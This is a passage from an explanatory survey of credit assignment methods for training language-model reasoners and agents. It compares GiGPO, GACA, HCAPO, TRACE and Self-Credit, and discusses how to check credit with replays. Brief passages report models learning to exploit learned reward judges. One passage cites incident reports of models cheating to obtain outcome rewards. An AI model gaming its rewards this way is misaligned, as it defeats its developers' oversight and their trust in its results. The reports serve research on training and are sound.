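| Llama 3 8B | PPO with attention weights | 2.48 | 28.0% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | PPO with RED | 5.63 | 44.5% | 31.5% |

RED clearly helped the older model. With Llama 3 it raised the reward model's score by a similar amount, but the margin of wins over losses in GPT-4's verdicts rose only from 12.5 to 13 percentage points. Finer credit made the policy better at earning the reward, but that is useful only to the extent that the reward model judges responses well. Dividing the reward by attention weights did worse than plain PPO on both models, though this test comes from a paper proposing a competing method.

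### Checking steps with a program

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tries to make step scores more reliable. It objects that a process reward model is another learned judge. Developers replaced learned judges of the final answer with exact checks partly because models learned to exploit those judges, and a reward model that scores steps has the same weakness. The paper instead uses a program to check each step against a declared type, which states what kind of input the operation takes and what kind of result it must return. This check needs no labels, but it covers only what the declaration says. In the fraction problem, x = 7 would pass a check that asked only for a number.

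*LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from Lean, software that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language. These labels are more reliable than those based on sampled continuations, which can reach the right answer even after a false step. They can also be used for proofs with no final answer to compare. The verifier is still a learned model, so a policy trained against it could learn to exploit its errors.

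Zhang's survey of 69 papers up to July 2026 doesn't rank the methods, because their results come from different set-ups. Only 23 of the papers are about reasoning within a single response, while 40 deal wholly or partly with agents.

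## How is credit assigned across the many turns of an agent's task?

When a language model works as an agent, a single reward may have to cover dozens of tool calls and the responses to them. In this section, an action is one turn, which consists of the agent's reasoning and either a tool call or a final answer. Zhang reports that agent tasks typically take 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens.

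### Why turns are harder to credit than lines of reasoning

The environment can respond differently to the same action. A test may fail because a server is slow, and a web search may return different pages on different days, so the result after any turn depends partly on luck. Part of the environment is also hidden. Two attempts can have identical text up to turn 20 even though a file on the machine differs, so the same command works in one and fails in the other.

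Restarting also takes a lot of work and computation. VinePPO can generate its continuations from just the text so far, but to restart an agent at turn 30, a developer also has to restore the files, web pages and running programs as they were. Even where that is possible, the amount of computation soon becomes impractical. In the software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, each attempt has about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Evaluating one attempt with eight continuations from every turn would take as much text as 260 full attempts, or roughly 34 million tokens.

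Finally, most turns have no right answer to check against. Opening a page that turns out to be irrelevant may still have been sensible. Zhang closely read 42 papers on credit assignment for language models and found that 32 proposed a way around this problem, more than for any other problem. Nineteen dealt with the difficulty of replaying an attempt, and ten with hidden parts of the environment.

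### One failed search

Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, use a question about two people as an illustration: when did Catherine, of the birthplace of Franco Silva, die? Silva came from Genoa, and Catherine of Genoa died on 15 September 1510. Suppose an agent makes these six turns:

1. It searches for Silva's birthplace and finds Genoa.
2. It opens a page about Catherine of Genoa, which contains the date.
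3. It repeats its first search.
4. It repeats the search again in other words.
5. It opens Silva's obituary.
6. It opens another page about Silva.

The agent then answers with a date from the obituary, 10 November 1995, and gets a reward of 0. If two of eight attempts at the question succeed, GRPO gives every turn in this attempt an advantage of −0.58. The agent had found everything it needed in the first two turns, but those turns receive the same penalty as the fifth, which led to the wrong answer.

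Averaging over attempts reduces this error, as it does with single responses. Suppose five of the eight attempts searched for Silva's birthplace, including both successful ones. The search then gets +1.73 twice and −0.58 three times, an average of +0.35, so training still makes it more likely. But the noise grows with the number of turns, and averaging works only when some attempts succeed.

### Comparing actions taken in the same state

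The agent's own attempts often pass through the same state more than once. An agent that is still learning returns to the same search page or walks back into the same room, and other attempts at the same task do so too. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, used these repetitions to compare turns without any restarts. Their method, GiGPO, collects all the turns that started from an identical state and compares what followed:

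step advantage = discounted return after the turn − average discounted return of all turns from that state

advantage of a turn = GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt + step advantage

In one version, GiGPO divides both parts by their standard deviations, as GRPO does, and in another it leaves out the division.

Their example comes from a simulated online shop. In one attempt, the agent clicks the second item in a list of search results, sees that it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. In another attempt, it reaches the same list, moves to the next page and never finds the item. With a discount of 0.95 per turn and a reward of 1 for the purchase, the comparison without division looks like this:

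| Action from the results page | Turns until the purchase | Discounted return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click the first item | 1 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Click the second item | 3 | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Go to the next page | never | 0 | −0.60 |

The credits rank the actions correctly, but the useless click on the second item still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it. Without a discount, it would get the same credit as the correct click, +0.33, so GiGPO relies on the discount to penalise detours as well as to reduce noise.

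Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks with up to 50 steps, and on WebShop, the simulated shop. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states recurred during training, and the comparison added about half a second to a six-minute training iteration. After training with GiGPO, the 7-billion-parameter model completed 90.8% of the household tasks, compared with 77.6% after GRPO and 80.4% after PPO.

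If no state recurs, the step advantage is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO. More awkwardly, GiGPO treats situations that look identical as the same state even when they differ. For example, an agent that returns to the results page after rejecting the second item knows more than one that has just arrived.

### Deciding how much to trust each comparison

GiGPO adds its two advantages in the same proportion at every turn. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method called GACA, which varies the proportion according to how surprising the agent's response was to the agent itself. The measure of surprise is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens, which training has to compute anyway. GACA divides it by the average for the attempt to get a score c, and then sets

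weight on the step advantage = 0.5 + 0.25·c, up to a maximum of 1,

with the remaining weight on the advantage for the whole attempt. A response of average surprise has a c of 1, so 75% of its credit comes from the comparison with other actions in the same state. A response twice as surprising as average gets all its credit from there.

The idea is that an agent is uncertain where it has real alternatives, and that comparing them is most useful there. Fresh samples from a trained model partly support this. When the model responded repeatedly to the same situation, two responses led to different actions 18% of the time in the higher-scoring situations and 10% in the lower-scoring ones. But different actions can have the same consequences, as when the delivery robot was completely undecided between the front and back doors and the choice made no difference.

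These are the reported success rates, using the better of GiGPO's two versions for each column:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| GACA | 96.9% | 98.2% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

GACA's lead over GiGPO is probably smaller than this table shows. The figures for the other methods come from earlier papers, and later versions of the same software gave better results. HGPO, which also compares the histories that led to a state, reached 94.9% and 96.0% on ALFWorld. The GACA results come from one trained model of each size. The researchers evaluated the smaller ALFWorld model every five updates during training and reported its best result, from update 275 of 300. At update 150, its success rate was 92.2%.

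The comparisons within the GACA experiments are more informative because they used the same software and selection rule. On ALFWorld with the smaller model, the success rate was 85.9% with credit for the whole attempt alone, 84.6% with step credit alone, and 93.1% with an equal mixture. Varying the weights across turns raised it to 96.9%, so most of the improvement came from combining the two kinds of credit. Assigning the same weights to turns at random lowered success to 88.5%.

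### A critic that sees more than the agent

A critic is used only in training, so a developer can give it information that the agent will never have. *SWEET-RL* (2025) trains such a critic to judge each turn. On ColBench, a benchmark of multi-turn programming and web-design tasks, this method achieved success and win rates 6 percentage points higher than the other leading algorithms tested.

Hidden information helps the critic because it removes uncertainty that the agent's choice didn't cause. A critic with access to what the user wants can detect after two turns that the work is going in the wrong direction, even when nothing in the agent's input shows it. The information also meets the condition for a future-aware baseline. The user's wishes were fixed before the agent acted, and given the agent's input, they don't help predict which action it chose.

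However, such a critic can be misleading about a single conversation. Suppose half of all users want dates with the day first and half want the month first, but they don't say which. An agent that asks gets the program right 90% of the time. An agent that assumes the day comes first is right with all day-first users and no others. The critic is given the answer, so it values the question at 0.9 with either kind of user, but it values the guess at 1 with a day-first user and 0 with a month-first user. Averaged over users, the guess is worth only 0.5. The critic therefore gives the right incentive if the training tasks contain both kinds of user in realistic proportions. If nearly all the users in training want the day first, the agent learns to guess.

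### Asking a language model in hindsight

GiGPO looks forward from a state to what followed. Classical hindsight credit assignment works backwards from the outcome with the help of a trained classifier. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, replaced the classifier with the agent's own language model. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the model's input and measures how probable the model now finds each action it took. The credit for a turn is

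hindsight ratio × discounted return.

The ratio should be the action's probability given the outcome divided by its probability without it. Tan and colleagues instead divide by the average hindsight probability of the actions in the same attempt. If three actions have hindsight probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the ratios are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. HCAPO limits extreme ratios, normalises the resulting credit across the group and adds it to GRPO's advantage. In successful attempts it sets negative hindsight credit to zero, so a turn that looks useless keeps its GRPO credit.

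Replacing the denominator changes what the ratio measures. Suppose a room has a single exit, and the agent takes it with probability 0.95 whether or not it knows the outcome. The true ratio is 1, so the outcome gives no information about this action. HCAPO would divide 0.95 by the attempt's average of 0.6 and get about 1.6, so an obvious action can look like an important one. Tan and colleagues justify their denominator by noting that hindsight probabilities average to the ordinary probability over all possible outcomes. That is true for one action across many outcomes, but HCAPO averages over many actions with one outcome.

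With the 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO still raised the success rate from GRPO's 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop. Sharing credit between neighbouring turns raised the ALFWorld figure to 96.9%. Agents trained with HCAPO took about 5.8 steps per attempt on WebShop, compared with 7.8 for those trained with GRPO. The hindsight calculation took only 8.3% of training time because the model just scores text it has already written.

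HCAPO's advantage over GiGPO is much less clear. On ALFWorld it is 0.6 points, well within the variation between runs. On WebShop, HCAPO's table lists GiGPO at 72.8%, but the version of GiGPO without division had reached 75.2%, which is higher than HCAPO's score. On questions that require web searches, HCAPO averaged 48.3% and GiGPO 47.2%. The later paper *GraphHCA* (2026) also starts from the difficulty of estimating the hindsight probability, and notes that HCAPO needs an additional pass through the language model to estimate it.

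HCAPO can't help with the failed search about Catherine of Genoa. It multiplies each turn's ratio by the attempt's return, which is 0 for a failed attempt, so all six turns get the same hindsight credit.

### When the judge knows how it ended

A language model that is told an attempt succeeded may give too much credit to an action that succeeded by luck. Suppose a shopping agent buys a jacket without checking the size in half its attempts and checks first in the other half. It succeeds in 30% of the attempts without a check and 60% of those with one, or 45% overall. The true hindsight ratio for buying without checking is 0.30/0.45, or 0.67, so that action deserves less credit than average even when the jacket fits. The ratio for checking first is 0.60/0.45, or 1.33.

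The judge can't estimate these numbers accurately without information about how often unchecked purchases fail, and HCAPO's judge is given only one attempt and its successful ending. Once the jacket is known to be the right one, buying it at once looks like an excellent decision and checking looks like a wasted turn. The shorter attempts in WebShop could therefore reflect better decisions, fewer precautions, or both. Zhang treats scores from judges, critics and probability ratios as predictions that need to be checked against real continuations before anyone interprets them as causal effects.

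### Measuring progress towards a known answer

During training, the developer usually knows the correct answer to a search question. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, used it to measure how much each turn had contributed. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before training. After every tool call, the copy reads the attempt so far, and they record the average log-probability per token that it gives the correct answer. The gap that remains is

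gap = 0.1 − average log-probability of the correct answer,

and the progress made by a turn is

progress = log(gap before the turn / gap after it).

Halving the gap earns a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, whether the gap was large or small. A search that finds nothing new earns zero. The rewards always add up to log(first gap / last gap), so padding the task with extra turns doesn't raise the total, as with progress rewards for lines of reasoning.

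A search may return only a list of links, and the evidence appears when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore credits each turn with a weighted average of its own progress and that of the next two turns, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. The last few turns also receive a share of the outcome's advantage. TRACE multiplies the result by 0.2 and adds it to GRPO's advantage.

Suppose the gap is 4 when the agent starts its search for Catherine's date of death. With the settings that Tao and colleagues used, the six turns get these advantages:

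| Turn | Gap afterwards | Progress | GRPO, two of eight succeed | TRACE, two of eight succeed | TRACE, all eight fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for birthplace | 2 | +0.69 | −0.58 | −0.43 | +0.15 |
| 2. Open page on Catherine | 0.5 | +1.39 | −0.58 | −0.46 | +0.11 |
| 3. Repeat search | 0.5 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.61 | −0.04 |
| 4. Repeat search again | 0.5 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.74 | −0.05 |
| 5. Open obituary | 1 | −0.69 | −0.58 | −0.80 | −0.08 |
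| 6. Open another page on Silva | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.76 | 0 |

The useful early turns score higher than the later ones in both cases, but TRACE fully spares them the penalty for the wrong answer only when every attempt fails. When two attempts in the group succeed, the penalty outweighs the credit for their progress, so these turns become less likely, though by less than under GRPO. A turn would need a credit of about 2.9, before the multiplication by 0.2, to offset the penalty completely. The case where every attempt fails still matters because it is common on hard questions, and GRPO gives every turn a zero there.

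Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. Attempts could contain up to 60 tool calls. The main test was BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult questions about a fixed collection of documents:

| Training | 4 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| GRPO | 30.0% | 36.4% |
| GiGPO | 27.7% | 33.0% |
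| GSPO | 29.7% | 39.7% |
| TRACE | 35.6% | 42.6% |

GSPO is a version of GRPO that corrects for policy changes per sequence instead of per token. TRACE also had the highest score of these methods on three benchmarks that use the live web, although training used only stored documents. Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from the outcome reward. GRPO alone accounts for 22.8 of the 28.4 points the smaller model gained. Each figure comes from a single training run.

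In further tests with the smaller model, TRACE reached 35.5% accuracy when rewarding the logarithm of the ratio and 32.4% when rewarding the plain change in log-probability. Without any credit from progress, accuracy fell to 30.0%, and looking too many turns ahead lowered it to 28.9%.

The method requires a short answer that the developer knows in advance. Tao and colleagues doubt that it would work for a change to several files of code, where many solutions are correct and the probability of any one of them is a poor measure of progress. The measure can also reward luck. If the agent types a wild but correct guess into a search box, the guess becomes part of the frozen model's input, which makes the correct answer more probable whatever the search returns.

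### Letting the agent cite its own turns

In Self-Credit, Yin and colleagues use the agent's citations as a first guess at which turns deserve credit, without needing the probability of a correct answer. When an attempt grows too long for the model's input, the agent writes a summary to replace the earlier text and cites the turns that supplied important evidence.

An agent could cite everything, so they check the citations against the other attempts at the same question. Two searches count as the same turn if they return mostly the same documents. Self-Credit then multiplies GRPO's advantage for a cited turn by a weight:

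- In a successful attempt, the turn gets a large bonus if at least two successful attempts cited it and no failed one did. It gets no bonus if a failed attempt also cited it, and a smaller bonus otherwise.
- In a failed attempt, the turn gets an additional penalty if at least two failed attempts cited it and no successful one did. Otherwise its advantage doesn't change.

Suppose successful attempts cited the search for Silva's birthplace, while two failed attempts cited his obituary. In the failed attempt, the first turn keeps its −0.58, while the fifth gets −0.87 with a penalty weight of 1.5. The method therefore adds no blame to the useful search, but it never reduces the blame that search already had.

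Yin and colleagues tested Self-Credit on BrowseComp-Plus with Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. They averaged three runs:

| Training | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| GRPO | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| GiGPO | 26.1% | 38.2% |
| SUPO (summaries without turn credit) | 32.1% | 36.9% |
| ECHO (credit for turns the agent selects in successful attempts) | 32.1% | 41.4% |
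| Self-Credit | 40.6% | 47.0% |

SUPO is the most useful comparison because it also trains the agent to summarise. Self-Credit beat it by 8.5 and 10.1 points, so the gain doesn't come from the summaries alone. But the test contained only 83 questions, so Self-Credit's lead over ECHO with the larger model is about five questions.

The penalties for repeated failures were essential. Without them, accuracy fell to 26.5% for the smaller model and 34.9% for the larger one. The smaller model searched too much and failed to commit to an answer, probably because searches earned bonuses and were never penalized. Replacing the agent's citations with random ones gave accuracies of 32.5% and 38.6%, so the agent's own choice of turns helped.

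### How far the results reach

The evidence for GiGPO, HCAPO and GACA comes mostly from ALFWorld and WebShop, with models of at most 7 billion parameters. In the set-up these methods share, WebShop allows 15 steps, and a trained agent needs about six. Tasks in these benchmarks are closer in length to a short conversation than to the attempts of 100,000 tokens or more that Zhang describes. The best reported success rate on ALFWorld is above 98%, which leaves little room to tell better methods apart.

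GiGPO beat GRPO by about 13 points on ALFWorld, but on BrowseComp-Plus it did worse than GRPO in three of four comparisons. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, Yin and colleagues measured 13.3% for GiGPO and 34.3% for GRPO. The BrowseComp-Plus and GAIA results come from researchers proposing a competing method, who may have tuned GiGPO less carefully than their own. Still, the pattern is what one would expect, because an agent in ALFWorld's simulated household keeps returning to identical rooms, whereas every search produces a different page of results.

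TRACE and Self-Credit partly answer the objection. Agents trained with Self-Credit took 38 to 39 turns on average, and their gains hold for models of up to 32 billion parameters. But TRACE limited each training attempt to 48,000 tokens, less than half the lower end of Zhang's range, and both methods depend on questions with short answers. These experiments don't test whether turn-level credit helps an agent that spends hours on a software project.

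### What companies disclose about long tasks

Meta published Self-Credit, and TRACE comes mostly from researchers at Microsoft. Both groups trained open models made by other developers, so their papers aren't evidence of how either company trains its own products. Yin and colleagues cite a 2026 technical report from Cursor as a precedent for having an agent summarise its own work during training. Summaries let an attempt continue beyond the model's input limit, but they don't by themselves divide the reward among the turns.

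OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident and the Qwen team's report on Qwen3-Coder-Next both describe models cheating to obtain outcome rewards, so such rewards are still in use for long tasks. The two documents don't establish how either developer spreads the reward over an attempt, or whether any of the largest developers uses turn-level credit for its main models.

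## How can one check that credit went to the right place?

Most of the evidence for the methods in the last two sections is that a model trained with the new credit rule scored higher than one trained with GRPO. A higher score doesn't show that the rule credited the actions that mattered. A rule that doubles every advantage, for example, divides the credit in the same proportions as before, but the policy changes twice as fast and may score higher after 200 updates. A rule that rewards unfamiliar searches can raise the score because the agent comes across more successes by chance, and a rule that samples extra continuations may raise it because of the extra computation.

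A rule can also train a good agent while ranking the importance of turns wrongly. Adding 5 to the credit of every action the policy might take at turn 3 leaves the expected update unchanged, by the baseline proof, but makes turn 3 look far more important than turn 10.

One control assigns the same amounts of credit to random turns. GACA did worse under this control, so the placement of its weights mattered. But this doesn't establish that the turns with the most credit caused the successes. Testing that requires running the task again with a different action. In this section, an action is one turn, except where an experiment uses tokens or messages.

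### Same situation, different action

Zhang's survey defines the credit of an action by a contrast:

credit = average reward after the actual action − average reward after a reference action.

Both averages start from the same state and, after the action, use the same policy, time limit and check of the result. The shopping agent succeeds 30% of the time if it buys a jacket without checking the size and 60% of the time if it checks first. Buying at once has a credit of −0.30 if the reference action is checking, and −0.15 if the reference is the agent's own policy, which does each half the time. If the agent always exchanged a jacket that didn't fit, the credit might be close to zero.

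The survey's first result applies when an experiment truly restores the earlier state. The experimenter runs the task from that state once with the actual action and once with the reference action, and records the difference in reward. The average difference over many pairs of runs is an unbiased estimate of the contrast, provided that both actions are possible in that state and everything after them follows the same rules. This method needs no critic or other learned model.

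Using the same random numbers for both runs in a pair can reduce the noise in their difference without changing its average. With independent runs, the difference for the shopping agent has a variance of 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45. If every purchase that succeeded without a check would also have succeeded with one, the variance would be 0.21, and fewer than half as many pairs would give the same precision. Simulation researchers have used this technique since at least 1992. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) applies it to training language-model agents whose tools are deterministic or have stored results. The benefit is probably smaller when the two runs soon diverge, because the same random number then selects unrelated words.

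### The hidden coin

The survey's second result is that if part of the state is hidden, the record may not reveal even whether an action helped or harmed. Its example uses a hidden coin. The recorded text is always the same, the agent takes action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails, and the reward is always 1. Two different worlds fit this record:

| | Action 1 on heads | Action 1 on tails | Action 0 on heads | Action 0 on tails |
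|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second world | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent only produces the results in the first and last columns, which are the same in both worlds. In the first world, action 1 always succeeds and action 0 would succeed half the time, so the credit of action 1 relative to action 0 is +½. In the second world it is −½. Collecting more records of the agent's behavior would not show which world it is in, but restoring the coin and forcing the other action would do so almost immediately.

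The coin could be a status light that the agent sees but the log omits. The example works only if the agent's choice follows the hidden coin. If an agent chooses using only the recorded text and fresh randomness, a hidden file can't influence its choice, and attempts with identical text allow a fair comparison. But long attempts rarely have identical text. GiGPO requires only that the visible states match, so what an agent learned earlier can affect both its choice and its chance of success.

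In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) sort systems by how well a developer can restore them. If the record contains everything that affects what follows, including tool results and stored memories, restarting from it is exact. If something random is missing but the developer can draw it again with the right probabilities, the estimate is still unbiased, though noisier. If anything else is missing, the estimate may be biased. They recommend assuming this last case unless the developer can show otherwise.

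### Feeding the text back

A language model restarted from the middle of its own response, as in VinePPO, may not continue exactly as it would have without the restart. As a model writes, the computer stores intermediate calculations for each token. Feeding the text back as a new prompt recalculates them in a different order, which slightly changes the results because computers round numbers at each step. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one is chosen, and everything after it may then be different.

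In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured the effect on grade-school mathematics problems. He looked at tokens where the model's first and second choices were close, and estimated the credit of the chosen token by sampling continuations after each choice. He did this three times with the same random seeds. The first two passes continued from the stored calculations, and the third fed the text back into the model. Any disagreement between the first two passes is the noise floor, the amount by which supposedly identical runs differ.

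In the main test, with four continuations per token, the second pass changed whether the credit was positive, zero or negative in 15.1% of 636 estimates. Feeding the text back changed it in 33.8%. Across six set-ups with three models, the noise floor was 9% to 23%, and feeding the text back added 14 to 28 percentage points. Under a stricter count, it added 7 to 21 points.

Most of these changes were between zero and a small positive or negative credit, and the errors averaged out to about zero. They are therefore largely harmless to methods that average over many tokens, as VinePPO does, but they can change which individual tokens a method picks out as "critical". When Matteson selected every token whose credit had an absolute value of at least 0.5, two passes from the stored calculations shared 84% of their selected tokens. The overlap was 68% when the text was fed back.

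The disagreements disappeared when Matteson used software that performs the calculations in a fixed order, which makes generation somewhat slower. He ran this check in only one set-up, with 106 estimates. He also develops a tool for saving a model's state, which gives him an interest in the result, but he recommends the fixed-order software first.

### When two exact replays disagree

Even if the restart is perfect, the estimate is noisy when there are few continuations. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026) tested this in ALFWorld, a simulated household. It took four turns from each of 43 attempts and tried the agent's actual action and four alternatives at each one.

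 Each action had 16 continuations, and the whole experiment ran twice with different random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations.

The sizes of the credits agreed fairly well between the two runs, with a correlation of 0.74. The rankings of the 172 turns by importance agreed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.33, probably because both runs detected the few turns with large effects, while the order of the many turns with small effects was mostly noise. Rankings within single attempts agreed better, with a median rank correlation of 0.60, but ties made the correlation impossible to calculate for 14 of the 43 attempts.

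Haiyue Zhang also compared replays that used three continuations per action with credit signals that take less compute. The median rank correlation with the replays was 0.11 for a language-model judge and 0.02, indistinguishable from zero, for a version of HCAPO's hindsight credit. The signals may still be useful, because replays this noisy would hide much of any real agreement.

A further test used 30 failed attempts. A credit signal was used to select the turn to change, and sampled continuations were used to select the best of four alternatives there. With the hindsight signal, success was 8.5 percentage points higher than after repeating the original action at the same turn. Most of this gain may have come from trying several alternatives rather than from finding the mistake. When the turn was instead selected at random and the best alternative was used there, success was only 3.3 points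 lower than with the hindsight signal, with an uncertainty range for the difference from −2.1 to 13.3.

Replays are more reliable when the choice has a large effect. Chen and colleagues studied two models, one that writes a plan for a mathematics problem and one that writes the solution. They ranked alternative plans using four continuations each, then compared this ranking with one based on 16 fresh continuations. The rank correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two rankings that each used 16 continuations. For a critic trained on the same data, the correlation was only 0.29.

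In a chain of ten models, however, rankings of the first model's messages computed from two halves of the data hardly agreed (0.01, compared with 0.64 for the pair). The noise had roughly doubled, but the main change was that the alternative messages hardly differed in value. Low agreement can therefore mean that there was little credit to assign, as with the delivery robot's choice of door.

### Grades of evidence

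Zhang's survey distinguishes four grades of evidence for a claim about credit:

| Grade | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Restored experiment | Rerunning a team of models from a complete record with one message changed | The restart restores everything that affects the result |
| Observational estimate | Comparing recorded attempts that took different actions in the same state | Nothing else influenced both the choice and the result, and each action had a chance of occurring |
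| Model simulation | Asking a world model what another action would have led to | The world model predicts the effect of the change correctly |
| Prediction or opinion | A critic's estimate, a process reward model's score or a judge's verdict | The score agrees with real continuations |

A method of any grade can be useful in training. A judge that reads a whole attempt in one pass may improve an agent more per hour of computation than thousands of replays. But a judge's score supports the claim that a turn looked important. Only methods in the first two grades can support, without relying on a model's prediction, the claim that the turn changed the result. The survey proposes a standard form on which researchers would declare the action, the reference, how they restored the state and what would disprove their claim. Independent researchers have not yet tested the form.

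### Tasks with a known answer

The most direct check is to use a task whose decisive step is known in advance, such as key-to-door or the task described by Pignatelli and colleagues in which only the first action matters. A developer could build the same structure into an agent's task by hiding a password in one early file and requiring it 30 turns later. Opening that file should get most of the credit. The developer can vary the delay and the amount of luck separately to find out which makes a method fail. A method that passes may still fail on real tasks, where several turns can matter together.

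The same task can include actions that change nothing, such as checking the time. Their credit should average zero, with a small spread. The developer should insert these actions at random, because an agent that chooses when to check the time might do so mostly when it is already lost, and those attempts would fail more often anyway.

A method can fail this test and still train well. For example, some methods measure a model's contribution to a team by removing its message and rerunning the rest. Chen and colleagues show that this shifts the credit for every message the model could have written at that point by the same amount. Like a baseline, the shift doesn't affect which message is best, but it can mislead anyone who compares credit between models.

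On tasks without a known answer, developers can replay a sample of turns and compare the results with the method's credits. They should run some of the replays twice to measure how much the results vary by chance, and include turns chosen at random, not only those that a model identifies as its own mistakes. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that models are imperfect at choosing where to restart by identifying their own mistakes. New continuations corrected the answer nearly twice as often when the text before the chosen point was free of errors as when it already contained an error.

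Researchers still need to compare final scores, because correct credit is of little use if it doesn't improve training. They should give each method the same model, data and total computation, and train with each one several times. If a method generates 20 responses' worth of extra text for every response, GRPO should generate 20 extra responses too.

Chen and colleagues come close to this standard. They gave each method eight runs per problem and repeated the training five times. Their method reached 82.8% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 74.5% for a version of GRPO for teams and 69.3% for a method with a critic. However, the methods differed in more than how they assigned credit, because the new method continued two plans four times each while the others generated eight separate plans, so the models also trained on different data.

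### What published papers report

Zhang's survey checked 42 papers that propose credit assignment methods for language models:

| What the paper reports | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| A comparison with one credit for the whole attempt | 40 |
| A test that changes only the credit method | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for the comparison | 19 fully, 21 partly |
| A figure for the extra computation | 21 |
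| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Nearly every paper therefore compares its method with a simpler one, but fewer than half make the comparison fully equal, and fewer than a quarter repeat the training. Seven others repeat only the evaluation, which shows how much one trained model's results vary between tests but not how much results vary between training runs. Repeated training is rarer in papers on reasoning (1 of 15) than in those on agents and teams (9 of 27). The survey's checklist for future papers requires equal computation or an explicit comparison of it, but only recommends repeated runs.

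These proportions may not hold for the whole field, because the 42 papers are not a random sample. The survey found 56 papers whose main contribution is a credit assignment method, and its search may have missed others. A missing detail doesn't prove that a comparison was unfair, since the researchers may have matched the budgets without reporting it. A paper could also meet every standard in the table without comparing any of its credits with a known answer or a replay.
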